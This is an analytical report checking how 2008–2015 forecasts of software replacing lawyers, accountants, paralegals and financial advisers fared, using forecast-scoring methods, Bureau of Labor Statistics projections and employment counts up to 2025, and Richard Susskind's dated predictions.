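# How Forecasts from 2008–2015 of AI Replacing Lawyers, Accountants and Other Advisers Turned Out

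## Which forecasts are checked, and how

Professional advice is paid guidance from a trained, often licensed, person on a client's legal, tax, accounting, financial or medical situation. Between about 2008 and 2015, authors, economists, consultants and technology firms predicted that software would take over much of the work of lawyers, accountants, financial advisers and doctors. Sceptics replied that the work needed judgement and human contact that no program could supply. Many of the dates both sides gave have since passed, so the forecasts can be compared with what happened.

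The most prominent forecaster on law was Richard Susskind, a British academic and IT adviser to the Lord Chief Justice of England, whose book *The End of Lawyers?* came out in 2008. In *Legal Informatics*, an edited extract from the book, Susskind (2010) expected the jobs of many traditional lawyers to be "substantially eroded and often eliminated", though he also foresaw new kinds of legal job. At MIT, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee published *Race Against the Machine*, a book about the effect of information technology on jobs and wages, in 2011. Frey and Osborne (2013), in the Oxford working paper *The Future of Employment*, estimated how susceptible 702 occupations were to computerisation. Vendors made bolder claims, such as the start-up Ross Intelligence's advertisement for a "brand new Super Intelligent Attorney". Remus and Levy (2017) collected this and many similar claims in *Can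 Robots Be Lawyers?* and mostly doubted them. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) also continued to publish ten-year employment estimates for each occupation, known here as the BLS projections, which drew far less attention.

### What prompted the forecasts

The forecasts followed the financial crisis of 2008. The ABA Journal's *Legal Futurist* quoted Susskind's view that "the party is now over" for law firms, because the credit crunch would lead clients to want more work for lower fees. WSIU's *How Technology Is Eliminating Higher-Skill Jobs*, a broadcast report on a conference at Harvard and MIT, noted that US production had returned to its pre-recession level with millions fewer workers. Wladawsky-Berger (2011), writing about Brynjolfsson and McAfee's book, found this jobless recovery more perplexing than the job losses of the recession, and automation was one possible explanation.

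A recession can also shrink a profession without any automation, which complicates every check of an employment claim from those years. Remus and Levy attributed the loss of junior posts in large law firms mainly to a weak market for lawyers, which the financial crisis made worse. They added that firms had by then already moved much of the juniors' document review to cheaper contract lawyers.

Computers had also surprised experts. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving in traffic as their example of work that computers could not easily take over, since nobody could write down all the rules for a left turn against oncoming cars. Their view was supported that year when the best entrant in a US defence agency's 142-mile desert race for driverless vehicles failed within eight miles. But in October 2010 Google announced that it had cars driving themselves. Brynjolfsson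 and McAfee told this story in *Winning the Race With Ever-Smarter Machines*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, alongside the 2011 victory of IBM's Watson on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and Frey and Osborne retold it. The story is good evidence that confident statements about what computers will never do can prove wrong, but much weaker evidence about how soon clients would trust a program to handle a divorce.

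Susskind's 20-year forecast from 1996 was based on the arrival of the Web, and his later book relied heavily on outsourcing and on an English reform that would let non-lawyers invest in law firms. Much of what he expected could therefore come true without artificial intelligence.

### The software of the time, and language models

The examples that forecasters cited relied mostly on three techniques. The oldest was the expert system, a set of rules that a specialist states and a programmer writes down. Susskind and the Oxford lawyer Phillip Capper built one in the 1980s, the Latent Damage System, whose only function was to work out the last date on which a claimant could sue over hidden damage. The user answered a series of questions, and the program followed the answers through a decision tree with more than two million possible paths to give a date and an explanation. It cut research time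 from hours to minutes, and Capper admitted that it frequently outperformed him.

Document assembly applies the same idea to drafting. A program starts with a template, asks the user for names, dates and choices, and fills in or drops clauses accordingly. *Machine Generated Legal Documents* (2021) divides the content of legal documents into canned text, mechanical writing and bespoke writing, which draws on a lawyer's analysis of unusual facts. Assembly programs handled the more routine content. By 2021 a Stanford index listed around 250 companies selling such programs.

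Statistical classifiers were the new element. Nobody writes the rules for a classifier; the software estimates them from past decisions. Remus and Levy explain the method with a judge who hears malpractice cases. Let Y be 1 if the plaintiff wins and 0 if the defendant does, and let X₁, X₂ and so on stand for features of the case. The software looks for the weights β that best fit the judge's earlier rulings in

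Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + error

and then applies those weights to a new case. The method has two weak points. If the judge rules differently on identical facts, there is no pattern to find. And if every past plaintiff was a woman, the model may fail when a man sues. Software of this kind could sort documents by the thousand, but it needed a separate set of examples for each question, and its answer was a label or a probability.

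A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, is also statistical, but its developers train it on a far more general task. They adjust a very large neural network until it predicts the next fragment of text well across an enormous body of writing, then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers. The resulting model generates text, and the same model can draft a lease, summarise a medical file and answer a tax question from instructions in ordinary language, even though nobody wrote rules or gathered past rulings for those jobs. It can also make fluent mistakes, such as citing a case that does not exist, which a template could hardly do. Remus and Levy mention early neural language models in a footnote, as another way to measure whether two passages have similar meanings.

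A finding that software could not write a legal brief in 2016 reflects the limits of rules, templates and classifiers, and is weak evidence about what a language model can do. Evidence about what happened once a machine could do a task (who bought it, what clients did, how many people kept their jobs) depends less on the technique, so it applies better to language models.

### Three kinds of forecast

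Capability forecasts are easy to confuse with adoption and employment forecasts. A capability forecast is about what machines will be able to do by some date. An adoption forecast is about how widely people will use a technology by then, and an employment forecast is about how many people will work in an occupation by then.

Suppose lawyers in one region write 1,000 wills a year, spending five hours on each and charging $1,000. A new program does three of those five hours of work and makes no more errors than a lawyer, so the capability forecast is right. Every firm buys it, so the adoption forecast is right too. Competition then pushes the price down to $400. If the lower price raises demand to 2,500 wills a year, the lawyers still spend 5,000 hours a year on wills, and the region needs as many of them as before.

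The result depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the amount bought when the price falls by one percent. In this example, a 60 percent price cut raised sales by 150 percent, an elasticity of 2.5. With an elasticity of 1, lawyers would write 1,600 wills in 3,200 hours, and more than a third of the work would be gone. Either elasticity could be realistic for law. Remus and Levy cite many estimates that more than 75 percent of civil legal need in the United States goes unmet, which leaves a lot of room for new customers. Yet for their own calculations they assumed constant demand, which they called unrealistic in the long run but plausible for the flat legal market after 2008.

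Elasticity is only one of the things that affect how many people an occupation employs. Michael Handel, in a 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, points out that a growing population needs more of most services, and that firms often give staff new tasks when a machine takes an old one. (A task is one piece of work within a job, such as reviewing documents or meeting a client.) Accountants are the usual example. Evans, in *Predicting AI job exposure*, notes that their numbers kept rising through a century of office automation. An occupation can also shrink because of a slump or a change in the law. Displacement means a fall in the number of people employed in an occupation *because* machines do the work, so a falling headcount alone does not establish it.

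Readers often mistook forecasts of what technology could do for forecasts of job losses. Frey and Osborne's famous estimate that 47 percent of US employment was at risk concerned what computers might become able to do. It is closer to a measure of exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or assist, than to a count of lost jobs. Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to forecast future changes in the occupational composition" of the labour market.

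### The test for each forecast

To check a forecast, one has to establish six things:

1. the exact claim, and which of the three kinds it is;
2. the date by which it should come true;
3. the quantity that would show whether it had;
4. the baseline, meaning the simple prediction, such as a continued trend, that the forecast must beat to be useful;
5. the outcome;
6. whether the deadline has passed.

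Many forecasts are worded too vaguely to check against the outcome. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked at the track record of predictions made ten or more years ahead and learned little from it, largely because of their wording. A 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to check. A 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is harder, because nobody said how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Another 1964 forecast, of a central data store with "wide access", came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions.

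*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) describes a "clairvoyance test" for forecasting questions. A question passes if a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what the words mean. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy includes something similar in its staff's paperwork, a template that reads "With X% confidence", then the prediction, then "by time Y".

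Few forecasts about the professions would fit that form. Susskind's book, as quoted by Adam Smith, Esq., a website on the business of law, predicted that lawyers unwilling to change their ways would "in the coming decade, struggle to survive". The prediction has a date, roughly 2018, but no quantity, so "struggle" could describe a bankrupt firm or a prosperous one with anxious partners. Frey and Osborne's argument that legal writing would "soon" be automated has neither a date nor a quantity. Remus and Levy objected that nobody can prove or refute forecasts that point to "an undefined future".

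A forecast with an exact date can still be hard to check. For *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014), Pew Research Center asked 1,896 experts whether AI and robots would have displaced more jobs than they had created by 2025. Of these, 48 percent said yes and 52 percent said no. That date has passed, but official statistics count people in work and do not record which jobs AI created or eliminated, so total employment is only indirect evidence.

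Forecasts need to be compared with a baseline because some are easy to get right. Anyone could have predicted in 2008, for example, that lawyers would use more software in 2018. For employment, the two natural baselines are the occupation's own past trend and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projection, and Handel's article for the Bureau uses both. These baselines are harder to beat than they look. Tetlock and colleagues recall that in Tetlock's earlier work on political forecasts, experts had trouble doing better than a simple extrapolation of base rates when predicting leaders' turnover, policy changes and economic indicators.

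A forecast that missed its deadline may have been too early or wrong altogether. Suppose someone predicted in 2010 that a program would draft most wills by 2016. If programs passed the halfway mark in 2023, the forecast was too early, since it was right about the direction but not the speed. If their share was a tenth in 2026 and had stopped growing, the forecast was wrong. The distinction matters little to a student who gave up law school because of the forecast. It matters more to someone weighing the same person's next forecast, because a forecaster who was merely early may have understood what was going on. Even then, the forecaster was partly lucky if the programs of 2023 worked on a principle that nobody had in mind in 2010.

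Any failed forecaster can claim to have been too early, so the verdict "too early" should go only to claims whose event did later happen. Forecasts whose deadlines are still ahead get no verdict yet. Frey and Osborne allowed "perhaps a decade or two" for their jobs at risk, a span that ends between 2023 and 2033. That range is looser than it sounds, because an event with an independent 5 percent chance of happening each year has about a 40 percent chance of happening within ten years (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and about a 64 percent chance within twenty.

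### Scoring stated probabilities

When a forecaster gives probabilities, calibration is a better test than marking each forecast right or wrong. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the predicted events occur. A forecaster who gives ten events an 80 percent chance each is well calibrated if eight of them happen.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An 80 percent forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. If a person gives ten events an 80 percent chance each and eight of them happen, the average score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) ÷ 10 = 0.16. Forecasting the same ten events at 50 percent would score 0.25, and forecasting them at 100 percent would score 0.20. If only four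 of the ten had happened, the 80 percent forecasts would have averaged 0.40, much worse than the 0.25 for 50 percent forecasts.

These tools are hard to apply to the forecasts of 2008 to 2015. Pew's 48 percent is a share of experts, not a measure of how sure each of them was. Treated as a probability, it would score between 0.23 and 0.27 whatever happened, about the same as a coin toss. Frey and Osborne did publish a probability for each occupation, but they said we can judge whether an occupation is truly computerisable only once it has been computerised, at an indeterminate future point. On those terms, an occupation that has not been computerised never counts as a miss.

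Tetlock and colleagues scored predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about subjects that change slowly, over periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not which borders would move. The samples were small, and the size of a profession is a different kind of quantity, but the result is a reason not to dismiss a forecast merely because it covers ten years.

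### Why famous forecasts are a biased sample

People tend to remember bold forecasts. A case study for REF 2021, the British assessment of university research, credits Frey and Osborne's paper with having "rekindled a worldwide debate about automation". The university had reason to stress the paper's influence, but the influence was real, and a paper predicting modest change in most offices would have struggled to match it. Fame also shaped the expert surveys, since Pew Research Center found its respondents partly by looking for people who were already widely quoted. Sceptical forecasts are remembered selectively too. Levy and Murnane's doubt that a computer could make a left turn across traffic is famous because events overtook it so quickly.

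A tally of well-known predictions therefore cannot show how good forecasters are in general. Muehlhauser observed that people who believe in long-range forecasting cite a few prescient examples, while skeptics cite a few disasters. Even systematic reviewers disagree. According to a forum summary, *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, Luu went through past predictions in detail and judged the futurists' record "overall quite bad", while others had found it respectable. The verdict can depend heavily on how generously a reviewer reads a vague sentence, so the marking rules have to be set before any forecast is marked.

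The BLS projections are a partial remedy. The bureau publishes them on a regular schedule for occupations across the whole economy, whether or not the results are interesting, and each includes a number and a date.

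## What official projections expected and what employment did

### How the bureau makes its projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects the size of the labour force, then total output and employment, then the jobs in each industry, and finally divides each industry's jobs among occupations. Suppose law offices employ 1,000 people, 400 of them lawyers. If the bureau expects the industry to grow to 1,100 jobs and the lawyers' share to fall from 40 to 38 percent, it will project 418 lawyers, a rise of 4.5 percent. The bureau would usually account for new software by adjusting that share.

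In the technical note to *Employment Projections* (2026), released on 27 August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace and that the economy will be at full employment in the target year. Given full employment, an equal rise in productivity across industries increases output but does not change employment. The projections therefore could not predict mass unemployment even if it were coming. They can show one occupation shrinking while others grow, but the bureau has no data on which industries AI will make more productive, and it adjusts for new technology only where it finds convincing evidence. The bureau acknowledges that its methods would be "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advanced much faster than in the past.

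The bureau calls its numbers a scenario under stated assumptions, not a forecast. But students and career counsellors use them to judge which jobs will be in demand, and because each number is for a specific year, anyone can compare it with actual employment that year.

### Projected and actual growth, 2008–18

Handel's 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics makes that comparison for 27 occupations that well-known works on automation had used as examples. Five of these occupations deal with law, tax or personal finance. The last two columns below show each occupation's growth minus the growth of all jobs.

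| Occupation | Projected growth (%) | Actual growth (%) | Projected, minus all jobs (points) | Actual, minus all jobs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 13.0 | 8.5 | +2.9 | +1.9 |
| Paralegals | 26.3 | 13.7 | +16.2 | +7.1 |
| Personal financial advisers | 30.1 | 30.4 | +20.0 | +23.8 |
| Tax preparers | 2.9 | −9.7 | −7.2 | −16.3 |
| Loan officers | 10.1 | −3.5 | 0.0 | −10.1 |
| All jobs | 10.1 | 6.6 | – | – |

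The shortfall in lawyers mostly reflected weaker employment growth across the whole economy. The bureau had projected 857,700 lawyers for 2018 and counted 823,900, about 34,000 fewer. Total employment also grew 3.5 percentage points less than projected, and the same shortfall in growth among lawyers would account for more than 26,000 of the missing 34,000. The remaining 7,000 or so, out of a profession of more than 800,000, would cover every cause specific to law, including outsourcing, clients' cost-cutting and software. Somebody who predicted in 2009 that software would keep the number of lawyers below the official projection would have been correct about the number, but software could explain only a small part of the shortfall.

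The general shortfall is clear in the bureau's last projections before the financial crisis. *Employment by occupation* (2007) projected total employment of 166.2 million in 2016, but employment was still only 161.0 million in 2018. The bureau does not try to anticipate recessions.

Employment of paralegals, tax preparers and loan officers fell 12 to 14 points short of projections in each case, and 9 or 10 of those points remain after subtracting the general shortfall. Software may have contributed, but each shortfall has other possible explanations. For paralegals, Handel points to offshore outsourcing of legal work and to pressure on legal costs during and after the financial crisis. The number of tax preparers grew by 5.2 percent between 1999 and 2009, when tax software was already in general use, so the software's existence alone cannot explain the later fall. Loan officers worked in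 an industry that spent the decade recovering from a mortgage crash.

One sentence in Handel's text understates the slowdown in legal jobs because it uses the wrong growth figures for 1999–2009. It gives 13.0 percent for lawyers and 26.3 percent for paralegals, which are the projections for 2008–18. His tables put the 1999–2009 growth at 19.9 and 40.3 percent.

Handel's list does not include accountants, so their projection has to be checked over different years. A GitHub user, skokenes (2015), reproduced the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections for 2012–22 in *U.S. Employment Projection Data for the year 2022*. They show accountants and auditors growing by 13.1 percent, from 1,275,400 to 1,442,200. The bureau later counted 1,538,400 in 2022, a rise of 20.6 percent. Total employment rose by only 15.0 percent from 2010 to 2022, starting from the 143.1 million given in an archived edition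 of *Employment by occupation*, so accountants grew more in ten years than the whole workforce did in twelve. The bureau underestimated their growth, although the comparison starts after the slump, which makes the outcome look better relative to Handel's figures for 2008–18.

### How good a baseline the projections are

A forecaster deserves credit for beating the bureau's projections only if those projections are hard to beat, so the table below compares them with three simple rules for the five occupations. One of the rules has a slight advantage because it uses data up to 2009. Each figure is the average gap, in percentage points, between predicted and actual growth for 2008–18.

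| Rule | All five occupations | Without financial advisers |
|---|---|---|
| The bureau's projection | 8.7 | 10.8 |
| Same growth as in 1999–2009 | 32.4 | 26.4 |
| The bureau's rate for all jobs (10.1%) | 11.8 | 9.7 |
| No change | 13.2 | 8.9 |

Extending the trend of 1999–2009 would have produced very large errors. The number of financial advisers grew by 87 percent in that decade and the number of loan officers by 49 percent, and neither came close to repeating it. (Those figures leave out the self-employed, but that can hardly explain errors of this size.) The bureau's projections were the most accurate overall because the one for financial advisers was excellent. For the other four occupations, assuming no growth would have been slightly more accurate. Five occupations are too few to rank the methods with confidence, but they are enough to show that the official projections are a modest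 standard for judging other forecasts.

Handel judges the projections more favourably. Together, his 27 occupations grew by 7.5 percent, against a projected 7.8, and he sees no reason to think the bureau systematically underestimates job losses. The total was close to the projection because two errors offset each other. The ten occupations he considered exposed mainly to recent AI and robots, among them financial advisers, grew by 13.9 percent, against a projected 8.7. The 17 that older computing had already affected, including the legal, tax and lending occupations, grew by 2.7 percent, against a projected 7.1.

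The bureau was worst at predicting collapses. It projected that the number of telemarketers would fall by 11 percent, but the number halved. It projected a 3 percent fall in computer programmers and an 8 percent rise in ticket agents, but programmers fell by 41 percent and ticket agents by 21 percent. A projection of mild decline is therefore weak evidence that an occupation will not collapse. Frey and Osborne had complained that the bureau's projections lag behind technology. The decline in ticket agents fits that complaint, because many of their functions moved to websites. The other two declines fit it less well, because the bureau's researchers mostly attributed the loss of telemarketers to do-not-call registries and caller ID, and the loss of programmers to offshoring.

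Occupations rarely collapse, however. Handel followed 669 occupations from 1999 to 2018 and found that 15 percent of them shrank by a quarter or more per decade, and these tended to be small. Among occupations that began with more than 250,000 jobs, as law did, only about 5 percent of jobs were in occupations that shrank that fast. About half of all jobs were in occupations that grew or shrank by no more than 10 percent per decade. A forecast made around 2010 that a quarter of lawyers' jobs would vanish within ten years therefore needed strong evidence specific to law, because the base rate for such a decline was roughly one in twenty.

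### Employment up to 2025

In August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published its employment counts for 2025 and projections for 2035. The table below shows employment in thousands. The first two figures for accountants are for 2012 and 2022. The totals for all jobs in 2025 and 2035 come from the bureau's *Top skills by major occupational group*.

| Occupation | 2008 | 2018 | 2025 | Change, 2008–25 (%) | Projected 2035 | Change, 2025–35 (%) |
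|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 759.2 | 823.9 | 863.7 | +13.8 | 904.3 | +4.7 |
| Paralegals | 301.5 | 342.9 | 404.9 | +34.3 | 403.8 | −0.3 |
| Accountants and auditors | 1,275.4 (2012) | 1,538.4 (2022) | 1,595.2 | +25.1 (from 2012) | 1,674.6 | +5.0 |
| Bookkeeping clerks | – | – | 1,532.4 | – | 1,446.8 | −5.6 |
| Tax preparers | 95.8 | 86.6 | 95.8 | 0.0 | 100.3 | +4.7 |
| Loan officers | 327.8 | 316.2 | 283.0 | −13.7 | 286.0 | +1.1 |
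| Personal financial advisers | 208.4 | 271.7 | 299.4 | +43.7 | 303.5 | +1.4 |
| All jobs | 150,930 | 160,959 | 170,281 | +12.8 | 176,199 | +3.5 |

Over 17 years the number of lawyers grew at almost the same rate as total employment. The bureau's profile *Lawyers* put the number at 864,800 in 2024, above the 2018 projection of 857,700. Paralegals and financial advisers increased much faster than the workforce, although forecasters had expected software to take over routine tasks in both fields. These figures rule out a large net fall in employment in either occupation by 2025, but the number of paralegals might have grown even more without the software.

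Loan officers are the only occupation in the table with fewer jobs in 2025 than in 2008, and most of the decline is recent. The bureau counted 354,800 of them in 2022 and a fifth fewer in 2025. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, and people take out and refinance fewer mortgages when rates are high, so the drop is poor evidence of displacement. The number of tax preparers was the same in 2025 as in 2008, but it fell to 86,600 in 2018 and rose to 109,500 in 2022. Depending on the years compared, their employment rose 26 percent, fell 13 percent or did not change.

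The 2019–29 projections that Handel also reports have three years left to run, but so far they look too low. By 2025 there were already more lawyers, paralegals, tax preparers and financial advisers than the bureau had projected for 2029, and total employment had also passed its 2029 projection. Loan officers were again the exception, with 283,000 jobs against a projected 327,000. The 2025 counts come about three years after the release of ChatGPT, but they are too early to show any effect of the far more capable models of 2026.

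### What the bureau expects from AI

For its 2025–35 employment projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics considered language models, image and video generators, and AI agents. According to the bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, most of the resulting changes to the projections were in computing, the arts and media, business administration and legal services. The bureau made these changes cautiously, reasoning that employers have usually needed time to work out how to use a new technology.

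In law, the outlook for support staff is much worse than it was in the 2019–29 edition, while the outlook for lawyers is about the same. Projected ten-year growth for paralegals was 26.3 percent in the 2008–18 edition and 10.4 percent in the 2019–29 edition. *AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025) reported 1.2 percent for 2023–33, and the latest projection is slightly negative. Projected growth for lawyers was 4.0 percent in the 2019–29 edition and is 4.7 percent in the latest one, though it was higher in some editions in between. The bureau's profile of the profession says only that firms may automate some routine work or send it to cheaper providers, and that price competition may lead them to rethink how they staff projects.

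Yet paralegal employment grew strongly while the official outlook for the occupation worsened. The bureau's profile *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* put employment at 376,200 jobs in 2024, and the count for 2025 is 7.6 percent higher. One year's change may be partly noise, but it shows why a pessimistic projection should not be treated as an observed loss.

Accounting is similarly divided, as the bureau expects 79,400 more accountants and auditors by 2035 but 85,600 fewer bookkeeping clerks, changes that nearly cancel out. Its projections for accountants have repeatedly been too low. The 2022–32 edition projected 1,605,800 for 2032. *It adds up* (2026), a bureau article on mathematical occupations, gave 1,579,800 for 2024, and by 2025 employment was within 11,000 of the 2032 projection.

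Alongside the new projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published a rating of each occupation's exposure to AI. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* explains that the rating combines five outside measures. Three estimate what AI could do in theory, and two use records of what people did with Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The bureau ranks the occupations on each measure, takes one median rank for the theoretical measures and another for the observed ones, and sorts the occupations into four groups from "low" to "very high".

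The rating does not forecast job losses, and it is partly out of date. The three theoretical measures consider only what AI could do by mid-2023 at the latest, so they leave out more than three years of rapid progress. An occupation's rank may have changed less than the share of its work that AI can do, but a student who takes "moderate" to describe current systems will be misled.

### Why the outlook for financial advisers fell

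The bureau revised its projection for financial advisers the most. Its 2024–34 projection was that their employment would grow 10 percent, from 326,000 to 357,200, which is labelled "much faster than average" in O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*, a page in the US government's database of occupations. In the next edition, the bureau projected growth of 1 percent, from 299,400 in 2025 to 303,500 in 2035.

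It is unclear how much of this is due to AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' August 2026 profile of the occupation, *Personal Financial Advisors*, says AI tools "may moderate demand for personal financial advisors". It also says retiring baby boomers will want advice, younger clients will inherit money, and many people will still go to a human adviser for complex decisions. The profile does not estimate the size of any of these effects.

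More than half of the revision comes from the lower starting count. With its old growth rate and the new count of 299,400, the bureau would have projected about 328,000 advisers for 2035, about 29,000 fewer than its old projection of 357,200. Slower projected growth removes another 25,000. The lower count may also partly explain the slower growth, because the bureau extrapolates from past data and a fall in the latest year weakens the trend.

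The profile does not explain the loss of 26,600 advisers in one year. A new definition of the occupation seems unlikely to be the cause, because the bureau bases its current list of occupations on the 2018 edition of the government's standard classification, and Handel reports the same edition for the 2019–29 projections. Advisers may really have left, the employer survey may have drawn a different sample, or the estimate of self-employed advisers may have changed.

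The longer series makes a measurement problem plausible. The bureau's count rose from 263,000 in 2019 to 327,600 in 2022, a 25 percent increase in three years that included a pandemic. New advisers usually need more than a year of on-the-job training, so firms would have struggled to add them that quickly. If part of the increase was a measurement error, part of the later fall could be its correction. Either way, this evidence is not enough to attribute the fall of 26,600 to software.

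### What the counts can and cannot show

Official series give very different numbers for the same profession. The bureau's projections put lawyers at 759,200 in 2008, including the self-employed. FRED's *Employed full time*, a St. Louis Federal Reserve table based on a household survey, gives 645,000 for that year because it covers only full-time employees. The employer survey, which leaves out the self-employed, counted 556,800 in 2009. Comparing that last figure with the 823,900 lawyers in the 2018 projections data would wrongly show growth of 48 percent in nine years, when actual growth from 2008 to 2018 was 8.5 percent.

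Industry totals can also mislead. FindLaw, a legal information website, reported 1.245 million jobs in legal services in July 2026. That number includes secretaries and paralegals but excludes lawyers who work for governments and companies. According to the bureau's profile of lawyers, only 51 percent of lawyers work in the legal services industry. Tax preparers are hard to count because the employer survey takes place in May and November, while tax offices are busiest in February.

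An occupational title also covers many kinds of work. Handel gives the example of accountants, some of whom mainly prepare tax returns while others never do. The occupation's employment total would stay the same if software replaced everyone in the first group and firms hired as many auditors, or if every accountant kept a job but did different tasks. The bureau counts jobs, so a person with two jobs is counted twice, and a lawyer whose hours or pay fell by a third would still be counted once.

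For these reasons the bureau advises readers to rely on the direction and relative size of a change, not the exact figure. A difference of one or two percentage points between lawyers and the rest of the workforce is too small to support a claim that software raised or lowered legal employment. The counts are better for testing predictions that a profession would largely disappear, though a steady total could still hide a fall in the hiring of new graduates if older members were putting off retirement.

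## Richard Susskind on the end of traditional lawyers

Between 2008 and 2025 the number of lawyers in the United States grew about as fast as total employment. Susskind, the best-known forecaster of the profession's decline, wrote mainly about England and Wales, where the regulator's register offers a second way to check his forecasts. He made his case in *The End of Lawyers?* (2008) and *Tomorrow's Lawyers* (2013), a guide for people entering the profession. *The Future of the Professions* (2015), written with his son Daniel, extended the argument beyond law. The thesis barely changed. In a post for his publisher, Susskind agreed with critics who accused him of repeating himself, but said that the technologies had changed.

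### How the argument works

Susskind got the idea for the title of his 2008 book at a dinner in the hall of a London livery company, one of the old trade guilds. People still buy cloth, candles and wheels, often more than before, but new methods of production displaced most of the craftsmen who made them. He wondered whether society might keep needing legal help but stop getting it from lawyers.

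Susskind's argument starts by splitting a legal job into parts, which he calls decomposition. In an interview in Nicholson's *Moving up the gears* (2013), he divided litigation into nine tasks. Experienced litigators had told him that law firms were uniquely qualified for only two of them.

Each part then becomes more standard. Andrew Boon, who reviewed the 2008 book for Jotwell, a journal of legal book reviews, lists the stages as bespoke, standardised, systematised, packaged and commoditised. With a lease, for example, a lawyer drafts the first one from scratch and keeps it as a template. The firm turns the template into a questionnaire that produces a finished document, then licenses the questionnaire to a client's own staff. Eventually any landlord can buy it online. ABA Journal's *How Law Practice Will Become Like Off-the-Rack Suits* compares the change to the move from tailoring to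 ready-made clothes.

Finally, the client sends each part to the cheapest source that can do it adequately, such as a paralegal, an offshore contractor, a cheaper law firm or a program. Susskind expected a smaller group of "expert trusted advisers" to keep the bespoke work. Other lawyers would build the systems, support the standard services, manage legal risk or combine law with a second discipline.

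Decomposition threatens particular firms much more directly than it threatens the number of lawyers. Suppose a lawsuit costs £90,000, spread equally over the nine tasks, and the client sends seven of them to providers who charge 40 percent of the law firm's price. The client's bill falls to £48,000 and the firm's income from the case falls to £20,000. To earn as much as before, the firm needs four and a half times as many lawsuits. Since the client's bill fell by 47 percent, that implies a price elasticity of about 7.5, three times the figure in the earlier wills example. But if the cheaper providers are other law firms, lawyers still do the work and the profession need not shrink.

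### The dates he gave

Susskind hedged the 2008 book heavily. He told Nicholson that he meant the title to provoke, as "a bit of a wakeup call", and he has always drawn attention to its question mark. He wrote that there would be less demand for traditional experts, but still some, and Boon quotes his phrase "incremental revolution". But he also gave dates, and the table lists the main ones. They come from his own extract from the 2008 book, the interview with Nicholson, and the passages of *The Future of the Professions* that the legal consultant Casey Flaherty quotes.

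| Year of forecast | What Susskind expected | By when |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Technology fundamentally changes how people get legal services | 2016, "give or take" |
| 2008 | Tools that analyse information catch up with tools that store and spread it | About ten years, perhaps a little more or less |
| 2008 | Lawyers may have vanished, as the craftsmen did | Perhaps 100 years, "maybe much less" |
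| 2013 | The change forecast in 1996 arrives | Before 2020 |
| 2013 | Technology takes over many tasks that seemed to need people | 2019 to 2021 |
| 2013 | People describe a legal problem to a computer and it answers | Not within a decade, but probably within the careers of that year's graduates |
| 2015 | Too little work remains to keep most professionals fully employed | "decades, rather than overnight" |

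By Susskind's own later account, the fundamental change he forecast for 2016 and 2020 had not happened by either date. His account is a fair test because he knows best what he meant by fundamental change. In Legal Cheek's *AI and online courts will flourish and replace ‘old ways of working’* (2019), he said that AI and online courts would replace the old ways in the 2020s, so he evidently thought they had not done so yet. Rose (2026), in *Susskind*, reports his view that, in the short term, AI in law still means improving traditional practice within the existing business model.

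Susskind overestimated how fast law firms would change, but his forecast about talking to computers was too cautious. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, nine years after the interview, and people were soon describing their legal problems to it. Its answers were often unreliable, but Susskind had said only that the computer would be able to offer answers.

### What became of his technologies

Susskind called the inventions that mattered most "disruptive legal technologies". The New Jersey State Bar Association (2023) quotes him as defining these as technologies that "challenge and replace" existing legal practices, in whole or in part, rather than merely supporting them. A tool that helps lawyers do the same work faster would not meet this definition.

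**Document assembly.** Susskind told Nicholson that, before 2020, programs that draft documents from a questionnaire would be to lawyers what the spreadsheet was to accountants. Plenty of companies sold such programs by then, some to the top of the market. SCL's *Has the Future Arrived?* (2016), a report of a lecture to the Society for Computers and Law, describes MarginMatrix, a system from the law firm Allen & Overy and the accountants Deloitte. It encoded the rules of several jurisdictions and drafted tailored documents, work that many lawyers had hoped to bill for. But almost every accountant came to use spreadsheets, and there is no sign that document assembly became nearly as common among lawyers. One obstacle, which Susskind had himself identified, is that a firm that charges by the hour loses revenue when a document takes less time to draft. Language models can now draft without a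 template, so if lawyers do get their equivalent of the spreadsheet, it may not be document assembly.

**Online legal guidance.** According to Michael Cross in the Law Gazette, Susskind predicted around 1998 that within 15 years the internet would be the natural first place to look for guidance on anything. Only 39 percent of solicitors had internet access at the time, and the forecast came true early. Getting people to act on guidance without a lawyer proved harder. Lawpath, an online legal service, has had more than 500,000 clients, but its co-founder Nick Abrahams, writing in the Law Gazette in 2025, recalled little interest in a version with no human lawyer. As a partner-level lawyer at a global firm, Abrahams has reasons to like that finding, but he also had reasons to want the cheaper version to sell. He also reported that English regulators had approved an AI-based firm, Garfield AI,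 which would charge £2 to send a letter demanding payment.

**Electronic legal marketplaces.** By 2008 a few clients were already buying legal services through online auctions, and Susskind later expected people to choose lawyers through sites with customer ratings. Cross judged his list of technologies "not bad", at least for parts of the sector, but gave no usage figures. This forecast is the hardest of the five to assess, because any online directory of lawyers could count as a marketplace under a loose definition.

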